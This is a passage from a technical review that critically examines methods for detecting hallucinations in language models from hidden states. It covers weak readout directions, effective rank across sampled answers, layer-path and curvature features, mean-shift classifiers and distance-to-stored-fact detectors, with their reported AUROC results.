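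| Model and layers | Sensitivity, boundary | Sensitivity, random | KL after large push, boundary | KL after large push, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, early | 12.76 | 12.74 | 2.33 | 1.20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, middle | 10.78 | 10.63 | 1.19 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, late | 5.85 | 5.98 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, early | 36.52 | 37.04 | 1.70 | 0.10 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, middle | 32.91 | 32.96 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
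| Qwen-2.5-3B, late | 20.76 | 19.89 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The boundary direction and a random direction have almost equal sensitivity in every row, and large pushes along the boundary direction change the output more than large random pushes do. This is evidence against the idea that the uncertainty signal sits in especially weak directions, because an unusually weak direction would have much lower sensitivity than a random one.

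The sensitivity values may also be unreliable, because rounding could erase much of a step of 0.001. Hidden states in Llama-3.2-3B have 3,072 coordinates, so a step of that size changes a typical coordinate by about 0.00002. Their average length is about 17, so a typical coordinate is about 0.3, and 16-bit numbers near 0.3 are about 0.0002 apart. Mudarisov and colleagues had the same problem with small random perturbations.

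Other measurements also fit the claim poorly. Ruscio and Thompson write that instruction tuning suppresses sensitivity along the boundary, but in their summary of Llama-3.2-3B, the instruction-tuned version is five to nine times as sensitive as the base version. Output confidence also sometimes varies with the type of question. In Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 0.047 on factual questions and 0.024 on the hallucination set. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the averages were nearly the same, at 0.251 and 0.244, which is closer to what the theory predicts.

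They also calculated which change to the hidden state would most increase the logits of words such as "unsure" and "maybe", and compared its direction with the boundary direction. The cosine similarity was close to zero in trained models, which they interpret as a broken link between detection and expression. But two random directions in thousands of dimensions also have a cosine close to zero. In a partly trained 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the similarity rose from 0.02 at training step 2,000 to 0.12 at step 50,000. The later value is about eight times what is typical of random directions in 4,096 dimensions, so that model did have some link between detection and expression.

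### A detector built from the weakest directions

*HARP* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for the view because it selects directions by how weakly the readout uses them and tests whether they predict errors. The researchers computed the singular directions of W and kept the weakest, roughly 5%. They call these the "reasoning subspace" and the rest the "semantic subspace", although the calculation shows only how strongly W reads a direction, not what it means.

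After the weak part of the hidden state was removed, the tokens that the model would have chosen stayed at or near the top of the ranking, so these directions have little effect on the output. Hu and colleagues also note that singular values are rarely exactly zero in practice, so the information is faint in the sense explained above.

They then trained a small neural network to predict from the weak part of each token's hidden state whether the answer was wrong. An answer's score was the highest score among its tokens. The network was trained on ten generated answers per question, which a program marked as right or wrong by comparing them with reference answers. The table gives the AUROC of the detector, the best competing method, and two variants with other features.

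| Model and questions | Best other method | Same number of features, no projection | Random singular directions | Weakest directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, NQ Open | 0.789 | 0.629 | 0.676 | 0.840 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.644 | 0.707 | 0.686 | 0.881 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NQ Open | 0.627 | 0.704 | 0.595 | 0.894 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.714 | 0.735 | 0.758 | 0.885 |

On TriviaQA, the detector reached 0.928 with Qwen and 0.929 with Llama, compared with 0.853 and 0.763 for the best alternatives. It also worked on questions from other sources. Its accuracy on NQ Open was almost the same whether it was trained on TriviaQA or on NQ Open itself.

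The comparison with other methods is uneven because the detector was trained on answers marked right or wrong, while perplexity, semantic entropy and most of the other methods use no such labels. Comparing the detector with its two variants is more informative because all three had the same training data. The variants scored much lower, which suggests that the weakest directions carry information that an arbitrary set of directions lacks.

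However, Hu and colleagues don't compare the detector with one trained on the full hidden state. Liang and colleagues found that a classifier restricted to W's strongest directions did almost as well as one that used the full state. If the weakest directions held most of the signal, leaving them out should have hurt performance more. But the two studies used different classifiers and questions, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, and the signal could be present in both strong and weak directions.

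The size of the features may also have helped. Hu and colleagues report that hidden states in the last layers have large components in the weakest directions. A network can learn faster from large inputs than from small ones, which matters when training stops after a set number of epochs, here 50. Rescaling every feature to the same variance would show whether the advantage comes from the information in these directions or just from the size of the features. Performance was best with 256 directions, out of 3,584 in Qwen and 4,096 in Llama, and declined with more. Hu and colleagues attribute the decline partly to overfitting.

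### Directions for words of doubt

Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, also look for uncertainty inside the network, but in nearly the opposite way. They start from words the model could say, such as "ambiguous", "unknown" and "doubtful", and find the changes at an earlier layer that would make those words more likely. If this method succeeds, it would support the idea of an internal uncertainty signal, but it wouldn't show that the readout barely reads that signal.

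The method takes 61 words of doubt and 348 words of certainty from published lists and sorts them into four categories: ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. It maps each word's unembedding row back to an earlier layer using an average Jacobian, a matrix that approximates the effect of the layers in between. In each category, it subtracts the average certainty direction from the average doubt direction. Finally, it makes the four resulting directions perpendicular to each other.

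To score an answer, Braun and colleagues take the hidden state at the end of the model's written reasoning, two-thirds of the way through the layers. They measure how strongly it points towards any combination of the four directions. They can compute this "cone score" without answers marked right or wrong. They then multiply it by the average entropy over the reasoning, to combine doubt the model could express in words with doubt in its token probabilities.

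They tested the scores on three models with four sets of questions, covering general knowledge, mathematics and graduate-level subjects. Wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning, and length alone had an average AUROC of 0.686. To remove this effect, they also calculated the AUROC among answers of similar length, which reduced the AUROC for length to 0.524.

| Model | Entropy, length-controlled | Cone score, length-controlled | Combined, length-controlled | Cone score, no control | Combined, no control |
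|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.661 | 0.663 | 0.684 | 0.731 | 0.732 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.689 | 0.667 | 0.710 | 0.715 | 0.743 |
| Magistral Small | 0.626 | 0.676 | 0.683 | 0.685 | 0.657 |

With length controlled, combining the cone score with entropy works better than using either alone in all three models, which is good evidence that the internal state adds information beyond entropy. The gain over entropy is 0.02 for Gemma and Qwen and almost 0.06 for Magistral. Without length control, the cone score and the combination have nearly the same average (0.710 and 0.711), and adding entropy makes the result worse for Magistral. Whether the combination is worth using therefore depends on the model and on whether the detector already includes length.

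The score captures more than expressions of doubt in the text. Counting doubt words alone gave a length-controlled AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.59. About 77% of Gemma's reasoning texts contained none of these words, and the combined score did just as well on those texts (0.686) as on the full set (0.684). The choice of layer matters more, as the cone score varied considerably with depth and performed best in the middle-to-late layers.

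Braun and colleagues also checked that the categories correspond to differences inside the model. For each category, they wrote 12 pairs of prompts that differed in little but the source of uncertainty. In one pair, a tag gives a kitten's weight as 9 kilograms in one prompt and a plausible 4 in the other. The average difference between the two hidden states pointed towards words such as "dubious" and "suspicious", although neither prompt contained them. This contrast is cleaner than the one between factual and impossible questions because the prompts in each pair share nearly all their wording.

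### Whether the model uses the signal

Information that a classifier finds in a hidden state may have no influence on what the model does. In a transformer, the final state at each position goes only to the readout, while later positions receive the chosen token and states from earlier layers. So the signal that Hu and colleagues detect in the weak directions of the final state can affect the text only through its small effect on the logits. The signal may be left over from earlier layers, where the model could still have used it.

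An outside detector can work with information the model doesn't use. But the claim that models hallucinate because they fail to use their own uncertainty is causal, so testing it requires changing the uncertainty signal and observing the output. All four studies intervene in some way, but their interventions differ greatly in strength.

Stolfo and colleagues made the most precise intervention. They fixed the normalisation's divisor, which isolates the route by which entropy neurons act, and showed that the model uses weak directions to set its confidence. They also found that neurons that lower confidence increase the loss when the model is right and reduce it when the model is wrong, as expected from hedging.

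Ruscio and Thompson trained a classifier to distinguish factual from uncertain questions using the hidden state at layer 16 of Llama-3.2-3B and layer 20 of Qwen-2.5-3B. They then multiplied the classifier's estimated probability that a question was uncertain by a constant and added the result to the logit of a word such as "unsure". Refusals on uncertain questions rose from 0% to 100% in Llama and 99.75% in Qwen. They conclude that the models had the information but lacked a working connection between it and the output.

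The experiment can't support a claim that strong, because it builds a new connection rather than testing the model's own connections. With a large enough constant, even a classifier that returned 0.5 for every question would produce 100% refusals. The study doesn't report the refusal rate for factual questions, so it is unclear whether the method distinguishes the two kinds of question or makes the model refuse everything.

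In another test, they added the difference between the uncertain and factual averages to the hidden states of factual questions. This changed the output in 99.75% of cases in Llama and 89% in Qwen, but often by breaking the text. In Llama, 55% of outputs fell into repetitive loops. An intervention this strong shows that the direction can affect the output, but not that it normally controls whether the model expresses doubt.

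Hu and colleagues asked a Qwen model for the capital of "Epsilon", a city they had made up. The unmodified model suggested "Kaiyuan". When they removed the weak directions at layer 22 or 23, it mostly replied that it lacked the information. If those directions carried the signal that the model lacked an answer, removing them should have made this reply less likely, but it became more likely. The result is only a demonstration, as they acknowledge, because they asked one question and did not test real cities.

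Braun and colleagues added one of their four directions to the hidden states while the model processed a prompt or reasoned about it. The model's responses then became hesitant and less confident, even on simple questions. This is evidence that these directions can cause expressions of doubt, as one would expect of directions built from words of doubt. The experiment doesn't test the weak directions of W.

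A direct test of the weak-direction view would use pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions with nearly the same wording. At a middle layer, experimenters would swap only the low-sensitivity parts of the two hidden states, identified with the Fisher matrix for that layer, and then run the remaining layers. If the model then refused answerable questions and attempted unanswerable ones more often than after swaps of random parts of equal size, the weak directions would be influencing its decision. If nothing changed, a detector could still use their signal, but it would not explain why the model answers when it should refuse.

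## The alternative of measuring the spread of hidden states

The detectors described so far use one hidden state at a time. Another approach measures how much several hidden states differ, without using the unembedding matrix. The reasoning is that a model's hidden states should be nearly the same across repeated responses to a question when it has the information needed to answer, and should vary when it is guessing.

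### From sampled answers to an effective rank

Wang and colleagues calculate their score in four steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the question, at temperature 1 (which leaves the model's token probabilities as they are).
2. Take the hidden state at the last token of each answer, from the layer halfway through the model.
3. Make these ten states the columns of a matrix.
4. Calculate the effective rank of the matrix from its singular values.

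For example, for two answers whose hidden states both have length 1, the singular values are √(1 + c) and √(1 − c), where c is the cosine of the angle between the states. The table also gives the scores that two related methods, explained below, assign to the same pairs.

| Two states of length 1 | Singular values | Effective rank | Log-determinant | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1.41 and 0 | 1 | −6.2 | 1 |
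| Cosine of 0.9 | 1.38 and 0.32 | 1.62 | −1.7 | 1.10 |
| Perpendicular | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0.0 | 2 |

The effective rank rises quickly between the two extremes, so two fairly similar states already count as 1.62.

Effective rank only roughly estimates the number of distinct meanings, even when different meanings have perpendicular states. If nine answers share one state and the tenth has a perpendicular one, the singular values are 3 and 1, the square roots of the counts, and the effective rank is 1.75. The exponential of the entropy over the two groups is only 1.38, so effective rank gives a single stray answer more weight than this entropy-based count of meanings does.

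The method also doesn't subtract the average state, so anything the states have in common lowers the score. Suppose we take two perpendicular states of length 1 and add to both the same vector of length 10, perpendicular to each. The states differ by as much as before, but the effective rank falls from 2 to 1.27. In the published examples for Mistral-7B, answers naming five different people had an effective rank of 2.51, while answers naming three different years had 2.73.

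An objection similar to the one about token probabilities applies here. If a model reads the same prompt and writes the same words, it reaches the same hidden state, apart from rounding. All the spread therefore comes from differences between the sampled texts, and the hidden states only determine how much each difference counts. Comparing hidden states may still measure similarity of meaning better than comparing words, but that has to be tested against other ways of comparing the same texts.

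### Results on short factual questions

The experiments tested Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B on four question sets. TriviaQA and Natural Questions test general knowledge, BioASQ covers biomedicine, and SQuAD tests reading comprehension. The table gives the average AUROC over the four sets.

| Model | Effective rank | EigenScore | Semantic entropy | Asking the model | Length-normalised entropy |
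|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.764 | 0.762 | 0.759 | 0.678 | 0.616 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.755 | 0.752 | 0.750 | 0.729 | 0.657 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.777 | 0.771 | 0.774 | 0.707 | 0.637 |

*INSIDE* (Chen et al., 2024) introduced an earlier measure of spread called EigenScore. It uses the logarithm of the determinant of the states' covariance matrix, which equals the sum of the logarithms of the matrix's eigenvalues. An eigenvalue of zero would make this sum infinitely negative, so the method adds a small constant, here 0.001, to every eigenvalue. If we apply the same formula to the squared singular values in the two-state example, identical states score −6.2, almost entirely because of the constant, and perpendicular states score about 0. Unlike effective rank, EigenScore also depends on the length of the states.

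All three measures of disagreement between answers did much better than length-normalised entropy. This is good evidence that sampling several answers helps, but the evidence for effective rank in particular is weak. That measure came first in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, but its average lead over the best alternative was only 0.002 to 0.003 for each model, and its largest lead on any single question set was less than 0.01. Wang and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

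The number of samples mattered more than the choice between these measures. On Llama-2-7B, sampling 20 answers instead of 10 raised the average AUROC of effective rank from 0.764 to 0.783 and that of EigenScore from 0.762 to 0.781. The choice of layer mattered little. With 10 answers, states from the last layer gave 0.763, almost the same as those from the middle layer.

Temperature had a larger effect. With the best layers chosen at each temperature, the average AUROC of effective rank on Mistral-7B was about 0.777 at temperatures of 0.5 and 1. It fell to 0.677 at 0.1, where the samples are nearly all the same, and to 0.644 at 2, where even well-known answers become erratic. Asking the model whether its answer was false did better at both extremes. A measure of spread therefore depends on how the answers were sampled as well as on the model's knowledge.

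### One response instead of ten

Generating ten answers takes far more computation than generating one, so Wang and colleagues also tried to measure spread within a single response. They calculated the effective rank of the states from every three consecutive layers of Llama-2-7B and averaged the results. The average was close to 1.9 for nearly every response and had an AUROC of only about 0.57.

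Wang and colleagues explain this failure by splitting the variance of a hidden state into two parts. The part they call aleatoric comes from the random choice of tokens. The epistemic part is the variation that would appear if training had produced different weights. They argue that the aleatoric part dominates within a single response and hides the epistemic part. But ten answers from one model also share the same weights, so by this definition their spread is entirely aleatoric, and the decomposition doesn't explain why sampling works. Wang and colleagues themselves call the argument heuristic.

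A second single-response method compares the states at different tokens. Medina, Isufaj and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs*, start from the idea that a model's states move in a consistent direction when it recalls a fact and wander when it makes one up. For a response of T tokens, they form the Gram matrix, a T × T table of the dot products between every pair of token states. Its eigenvalues λ are the squared singular values of the stack of states. They then calculate the Rényi entropy of order 2:

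S₂ = −ln(Σλ² / (Σλ)²).

S₂ is the logarithm of the participation ratio, so it requires no eigenvalue calculation. It is zero for identical states and ln 2 for two perpendicular ones. Its maximum is ln T, so dividing it by ln T and averaging over all layers gives a normalized value, S̃. The final score is a token-level score multiplied by 1 + S̃. The token-level score combines entropy with the size of the raw logits at the most uncertain tokens.

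They tested the combined score on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-12B and Fanar1-9B (an Arabic–English model) with six sets of tasks, including trivia, mathematics and long-form writing. Its mean AUROC was 0.676, compared with 0.655 for average log probability and 0.654 for asking the model whether its answer was true. The combined score was best or tied for best in 9 of 18 cases. Medina and colleagues say it was best in 13, but their comparison leaves out both of these baselines.

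Medina and colleagues never test S̃ alone, and they don't report results for their final token-level score without it, so the contribution of the geometry is unclear. The closest comparison suggests that the contribution is small. LogTokU, an existing token-level method, had a mean AUROC of 0.574, and the mean was the same when they multiplied nearly the same token-level score by 1 + S̃. Most of the final method's improvement over LogTokU therefore probably comes from its different token-level score.

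They also argue that multiplying the two scores works much better than adding them, which lowered the mean to 0.621. However, their token-level score falls as uncertainty rises, while S̃ increases. Adding the two as described makes them partly cancel, so the comparison isn't a fair test of addition.

### The path through the layers

Spread can also describe how a single hidden state forms across layers. In a transformer, each layer contains a small network called an MLP, which adds a vector to the residual stream. Eusebi and colleagues treat these vectors as steps along a path and describe the path with eleven features per layer, two of which are numerically identical. Some features measure the size of a step or the angle between consecutive steps, and others measure whether a step points towards the end of the path.

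One feature, cumulative coherence, is the distance from start to finish divided by the total length of the steps. A step of (3, 0) followed by one of (0, 4) gives a distance of 5 and a path length of 7, so the coherence is 0.71. Two steps in the same direction have a coherence of 1, and two steps of equal length in opposite directions have a coherence of 0.

A linear classifier learns from these features together with the maximum probability and their products. It had a lower AURC than maximum probability alone in 41 of 45 combinations of model and question set. The largest gain was for Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, where the AURC fell from 50.5 to 28.7 on a scale of 100. The gains tended to be largest where maximum probability did worst. The path features alone still outperformed maximum probability in 35 of the 45 combinations.

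The classifier learned from thousands of answers marked right or wrong, while maximum probability used none, so some of the gain may come from the training itself. For example, a model might often be wrong when it chooses "A", and a classifier trained on the probabilities of the four options could learn that too. Eusebi and colleagues don't include such a classifier. They do compare their classifier with one trained on the full hidden states from all layers, and the path features did as well or better in 24 cases. But on HaluSum the path features often lost a lot of information. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AURC was 21.1 with the path features and 13.0 with the full states.

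The features also relate to errors differently across tasks. In Qwen2.5-14B, errors on HaluSum were associated with unusually large steps near the end of the network, and a more direct path predicted a correct answer. On CosmosQA, errors were associated with sideways movement around the middle layers. Any single measure of the path's directness is therefore unlikely to work on every task. In preliminary tests on question sets left out of training, the classifier beat maximum probability in only some cases.

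*Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also trains a detector but assumes less about the shape of the path. It measures how much the hidden states vary across layers at each token, then gives the whole sequence to the detector. Most detectors use only the last token or an average over tokens, which can hide an error in the middle of an answer. The paper reports that its detector beats strong baselines, transfers better to new data and doesn't need a large training set.

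### Curvature and entropy

The hidden states at successive tokens also form a path, and King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, study how sharply it bends. They subtract each state from the next to get a step, then measure the angle between consecutive steps, which is 0 degrees when the path is straight. They average three recent angles and use the result to predict the entropy of the next token. The idea is that a model can extend a straight path more easily than a bent one.

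In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, the correlation between curvature and entropy was highest in the middle layers, at about 0.15, so curvature accounts for only about 2% of the variation in entropy. The relationship was weak at the start of Pythia's training and grew stronger as its paths became straighter.

An intervention gives better evidence of a causal link. The experimenters shifted one token's state by a fifth of the distance to the next token's state, ran the remaining layers and recorded the changes in curvature and entropy. They repeated this 300 times per token with different shifts. When the shifts were along the directions of the model's own path, greater curvature reliably went with higher entropy. Shifts in random directions also changed the curvature but had no consistent effect on entropy.

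They also trained small GPT-2 models with a penalty for curvature. These models had slightly lower entropy than ordinary ones on all three test sets but about the same loss on new text, so they became more confident without predicting the text any better. The experimenters measured the entropy difference only on sentences where training had changed the curvature in the intended direction, which biases the result towards the hypothesis.

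None of these experiments tests whether the model's answers are right, so they are evidence about entropy, not errors. The correlation between curvature and entropy is 0.15, so much of the variation in curvature is unrelated to entropy, but that variation could be noise.

### A shift in the average state

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) raises a different problem for measures of spread. Its results suggest that right and wrong answers differ mainly in where their hidden states lie, rather than in how widely the states scatter.

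The experimenters ran Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on answers or replies already labelled as factual or hallucinated. They averaged the last-token hidden states in each group. The line between the two averages is the mean-shift direction. They then trained classifiers with and without this direction on three datasets, two of which contain dialogues.

| Information available to the classifier | Average AUROC |
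|---|---|
| Position along the mean-shift direction | 0.834 |
| The same, plus four other directions | 0.891 |
| Full state | 0.928 |
| Full state, with a penalty on large weights | 0.952 |
| Full state without the mean-shift direction | 0.499 |

Most of the signal therefore lies in one direction that accounts for less than 3% of the total variance. But adding the other directions raised the AUROC from 0.834 to 0.952, even though a classifier that used only those directions did no better than guessing.

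A two-coordinate example shows how this is possible. Suppose the first coordinate is random noise for right answers and the same kind of noise plus 1 for wrong ones, and the second coordinate is a copy of that noise. The second coordinate alone can't distinguish the groups, and the first can do so only imperfectly. Subtracting the second from the first removes the noise and leaves 0 for right answers and 1 for wrong ones. Lee and colleagues find that shrinkage linear discriminant analysis, a method designed to use correlations between coordinates, closes about 73% of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952.

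The fall to 0.499 is weak evidence against a role for spread. Once the two groups have the same average, the best weights for logistic regression on its training data are all zero, so a result near 0.5 is almost guaranteed. The groups could still differ in spread. For example, if right answers lay at −1 and 1 and wrong ones at −3 and 3, no linear classifier could separate them, but their distance from zero would do so perfectly. Better evidence against a large role for spread is that the simple classifier matched or beat twelve more elaborate ones. Methods that chose directions by their variance also did worse than methods based on a difference in averages, by 0.01 to 0.13 depending on the comparison.

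If this result holds when models write their own answers, measures of spread leave out an important signal. A shift that moves all ten sampled states by the same amount doesn't change the differences between them. It can also lower their effective rank, as in the earlier example, where the shared vector reduced the score from 2 to 1.27. The shift that distinguishes a wrong answer from a right one could then make the wrong answer look more certain.

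But Lee and colleagues compare hidden states across many questions, while Wang and colleagues compare the states for several answers to the same question. A state's position and its variation between samples could both help to find errors. Lee and colleagues limit their claims to supplied answers, where the model never has to choose between alternatives. Supplied wrong answers may also differ from right ones in style, and a classifier could learn that difference without detecting anything about what the model knows.

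### Cost, labels and confounds

The mean-shift direction also differs between datasets. Lee and colleagues find that the directions for different datasets are roughly perpendicular, so a classifier that relies on one dataset's direction would be little use on another dataset. Measures of spread avoid this problem because they don't use a learned direction, but the best-supported one needs ten answers.

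| Method | Answers the model writes per question | Labelled answers used for training |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank across answers (Wang and colleagues) | 10 | None |
| Gram-matrix entropy with a token-level score (Medina and colleagues) | 1 | None |
| Layer-path features (Eusebi and colleagues) | 1 (a single letter) | About 8,000 per question set |
| Classifier using the mean shift (Lee and colleagues) | 0 (supplied answers) | About 3,300 to 16,000 per dataset |

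Wang and colleagues report an average of 9.5 seconds per question for effective rank and 11.7 for semantic entropy, which needs a second model to group answers by meaning. Nearly all of the 9.5 seconds is spent generating the ten answers. The method therefore adds almost no time for a system that already samples several answers, but a lot for one that would otherwise generate only one.

Effective rank is sensitive to paraphrase because it doesn't use a second model. When Mistral-7B answered a question about the temple of Vesta, some samples read "Vesta" and others "the goddess vesta". Every answer was right, but the effective rank was 1.71. In another example, Llama-2-13B gave the same two genes in different orders and sometimes added a third, which produced an effective rank of 2.03 for an answer marked as right. Semantic entropy is designed to ignore differences such as gene order, although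 it can also group answers incorrectly.

Length is a related problem, because longer answers leave more room for differences in wording. In one biomedical example, the model listed symptoms in long and varied answers, some cut off mid-word. The effective rank was 7.80 and the answer was wrong, but a right answer of that length might also have had a high score. Wang and colleagues don't report how well length alone would have done. Lee and colleagues found that length alone had an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.61 on their datasets, far below that of their classifier.

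Dividing by ln T doesn't fully remove the effect of length from the Gram-matrix score either. If the states spread evenly over five directions, S₂ is ln 5 whatever the length. The normalised value is then 0.70 for a response of 10 tokens and 0.35 for one of 100, so the longer response looks more certain even though the spread is the same.

Answer length can also affect the labels. Wang and colleagues mark an answer as right if its word overlap with a reference answer, measured by ROUGE-L, is at least 0.5. If they use the common form of this score, which penalises extra words, "It was the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin" scores 0.25 against the reference "gagarin" and is marked wrong. Wordy answers would then tend to have a high effective rank and be marked wrong, which would raise the AUROC even if effective rank contained no information about the facts. Marking answers by meaning and comparing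 only those of similar length would remove most of this effect.

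## Whether any readout measure can flag a confident error

Suppose a model answers "Sydney" to two prompts, "The capital of Australia is" and "The host city of the 2000 Summer Olympics was". Only the second answer is right. If both prompts produce the same next-token distribution p, then they also have the same entropy, maximum probability, margin and effective rank of F, because these measures depend only on p and the unembedding matrix W. No such measure can rank the wrong answer as more uncertain. AUROC counts a tie as half a correct ranking, so every readout measure would score 0.5 over many such pairs.

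A classifier trained on the final hidden state would usually fail as well, since p normally determines that state. A detector would need information from somewhere else, such as an earlier layer or the training data, to tell the two answers apart.

### How close real errors come to a tie

Two prompts rarely give exactly the same distribution. Both may put 0.95 on "Sydney", but the other 0.05 might go to "Canberra" and "Melbourne" after the first prompt and to "Athens" and "Atlanta" after the second. When the model is confident, this remainder determines the shape of F. If token a has probability 1 − ε and the other tokens share ε in proportions qᵢ, then for small ε

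F ≈ ε Σ qᵢ(wᵢ − w_a)(wᵢ − w_a)ᵀ.

The trace shrinks with ε, but ε nearly cancels out of the effective rank. In the earlier case with one likely token and ten unlikely ones, raising the top probability from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the trace from 0.19 to 0.02 but the effective rank only from 5.7 to 5.4. Effective rank could therefore distinguish a wrong answer from an equally confident right one if the unlikely alternatives to wrong answers pointed in more or fewer directions than the alternatives to right ones. No published study appears to have tested this.

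A confident error has a large gap between its top logits, which tends to put it far from any decision boundary, so the margin is likely to miss it. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues found that wrong answers lie closer to a boundary on average than correct ones, but their average includes hesitant errors.

Theory also gives a reason to expect near-ties. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) treats a model as a limited memory that should give high scores to facts and low scores to everything else. Its theorem implies that the most efficient use of that memory still places some non-facts in the same high-confidence region as facts. Two-layer transformers with about 9,000 to 33,000 parameters qualitatively showed the same pattern.

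*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) describes a case where a right and a wrong continuation of the same prompt start from the same state and separate when the model samples a token. Entropy and F at that position must therefore be the same for both. However, both tokens were probable enough to be sampled, so this kind of error need not be confident.

### How many errors are confident

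In *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory* (2026), Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete gave 12 models 1,500 questions from each of two sets and counted the wrong answers with an entropy below 0.1. If only two tokens are plausible, an entropy that low means the model gives one of them a probability of about 98% or more. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Wrong answers, TriviaQA | Share that were confident | Wrong answers, NQ Open | Share that were confident |
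|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1,234 | 0.3% | 1,365 | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 897 | 5.5% | 1,208 | 11.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 675 | 7.1% | 1,096 | 13.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 451 | 20.2% | 1,032 | 11.9% |
| Falcon3-10B | 576 | 6.4% | 1,109 | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 480 | 21.2% | 989 | 27.1% |

The largest Qwen model made the fewest errors in its family but by far the most confident errors. On NQ Open, it gave about 268 confident wrong answers and 511 right answers, so even if every right answer was equally confident, about a third of its confident answers were wrong. The same calculation for TriviaQA gives at least 9%.

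Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete explain the growth through the gap between the two highest logits. Entropy falls below 0.1 when this gap exceeds a cutoff c of roughly 5. If the gaps on wrong answers follow an exponential distribution with mean Δ̄, then

confident share = exp(−c/Δ̄).

For Qwen2.5-14B on TriviaQA, the formula predicts a confident share of 21% from a mean gap of 3.01 and a measured cutoff of 4.75. It fits 21 combinations of model and question set well (r² = 0.88). But it mostly converts one measure of confidence on wrong answers into another, so the fit doesn't show that size causes the growth. The confident share also depends heavily on the choice of model. Mistral-7B had nearly three times the share of Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, and SmolLM2 stayed near 0.1% at both 0.4 and 1.7 billion parameters. No model in this comparison had more than 14 billion parameters, so the trend may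 not continue in the largest current systems.

Among confident answers, entropy had an AUROC of only 0.54. A linear classifier on hidden states from about three-quarters of the way through the network reached 0.75, although it was trained on no confident examples. Earlier layers therefore seem to hold some information that entropy misses. Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete infer that about 25% of confident errors have no internal signal, but AUROC is the share of right–wrong pairs ranked correctly, not a share of errors.

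### Distance to the nearest stored fact

The same study proposes a detector that compares the hidden state with states from facts the model already knows. To control what the model knew, the experimenters invented 1,600 entities with names such as E000001 and gave each one a five-digit code. They taught the codes to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. When asked about entities it had never seen, the model still produced five-digit codes, often with high confidence.

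For each entity the model had learned, they averaged its final-layer hidden states over several wordings of the question to get a centre mᵢ. The score for a new question is the distance to the nearest centre:

score = minᵢ ‖h − mᵢ‖.

They call this distance the "geometric margin", but it is unrelated to the margin between two tokens. They interpret each centre as the middle of an "attractor basin", a region that the hidden state moves into when the model recalls a fact. On this account, an unknown entity has no basin, but the readout still produces a confident answer.

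The average distance was 22 for known entities and 133 for unknown ones. On 450 questions of five kinds, distance had an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.968 for entropy. The difference was much larger when the threshold had to catch every answer about an unknown entity. About 13% of those answers had almost no entropy, so an entropy threshold that caught them all would also have rejected 99.5% of the right answers about known entities, whereas a distance threshold would have rejected none.

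This result depended on how the model learned the codes. The experimenters had trained it with 53 different wordings. When they used only one, with the same number of entities and the same kind of LoRA, the AUROC of the distance fell to 0.434. In another version, the distance separated known from unknown entities perfectly at layers 29 and 30, but its AUROC was only 0.725 at the final layer, 36.

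The test on natural questions is much weaker evidence, though its result looks even more impressive. The unmodified model correctly answered 149 of 196 questions about capitals, languages and continents. The distance had an AUROC of 1.000, compared with 0.622 for entropy. The experimenters built one centre for each question the model had answered correctly, then measured distances for the same questions. As a result, all the right answers and none of the wrong ones had a centre made from their own question.

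A procedure like this can succeed even if the hidden states contain no information about knowledge. For example, if three unrelated states have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, each lies 0.82 from their average, while a fourth state of length 1 that is perpendicular to all three lies 1.15 from it. If the first three came from three wordings of a question that the model answered correctly, the distance would separate them from the fourth even though there is no basin.

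Tests on other questions avoid this problem, but the detector did poorly on them. With centres from capitals, the AUROC was 0.171 for questions about languages, 0.528 for continents and 0.476 for TruthfulQA. The detector thus needs a centre for each fact the model has learned, or for very similar facts, so whoever builds it must know in advance which facts those are.

Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete also trained a small network, using only questions about capitals, to take the hidden state and predict the distance. On questions about languages and continents together, the network had an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.670 for entropy. But both scored 1.000 on languages alone, and the network scored only 0.620 on the 36 continent questions. This is modest evidence that the signal transfers between subjects.

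The distance is also poorly suited to flagging the answer "Sydney", because a model that has learned a common misconception has a stored pattern for it, so its hidden state may be close to a centre. Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete acknowledge this limit. *Hallucination Basins* (2026) similarly reports that misconceptions form several basins, in which competing answers each have high confidence. At best, the distance can detect that a fact is missing, not that the model has learned something false.

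### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Labelled answers are another source of information outside the readout. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering, where accuracy is the probability the model gives to the correct option. They compared the trained confidence with accuracy and with output consistency, which is 1 − H/ln M, where H is the entropy over the M options.

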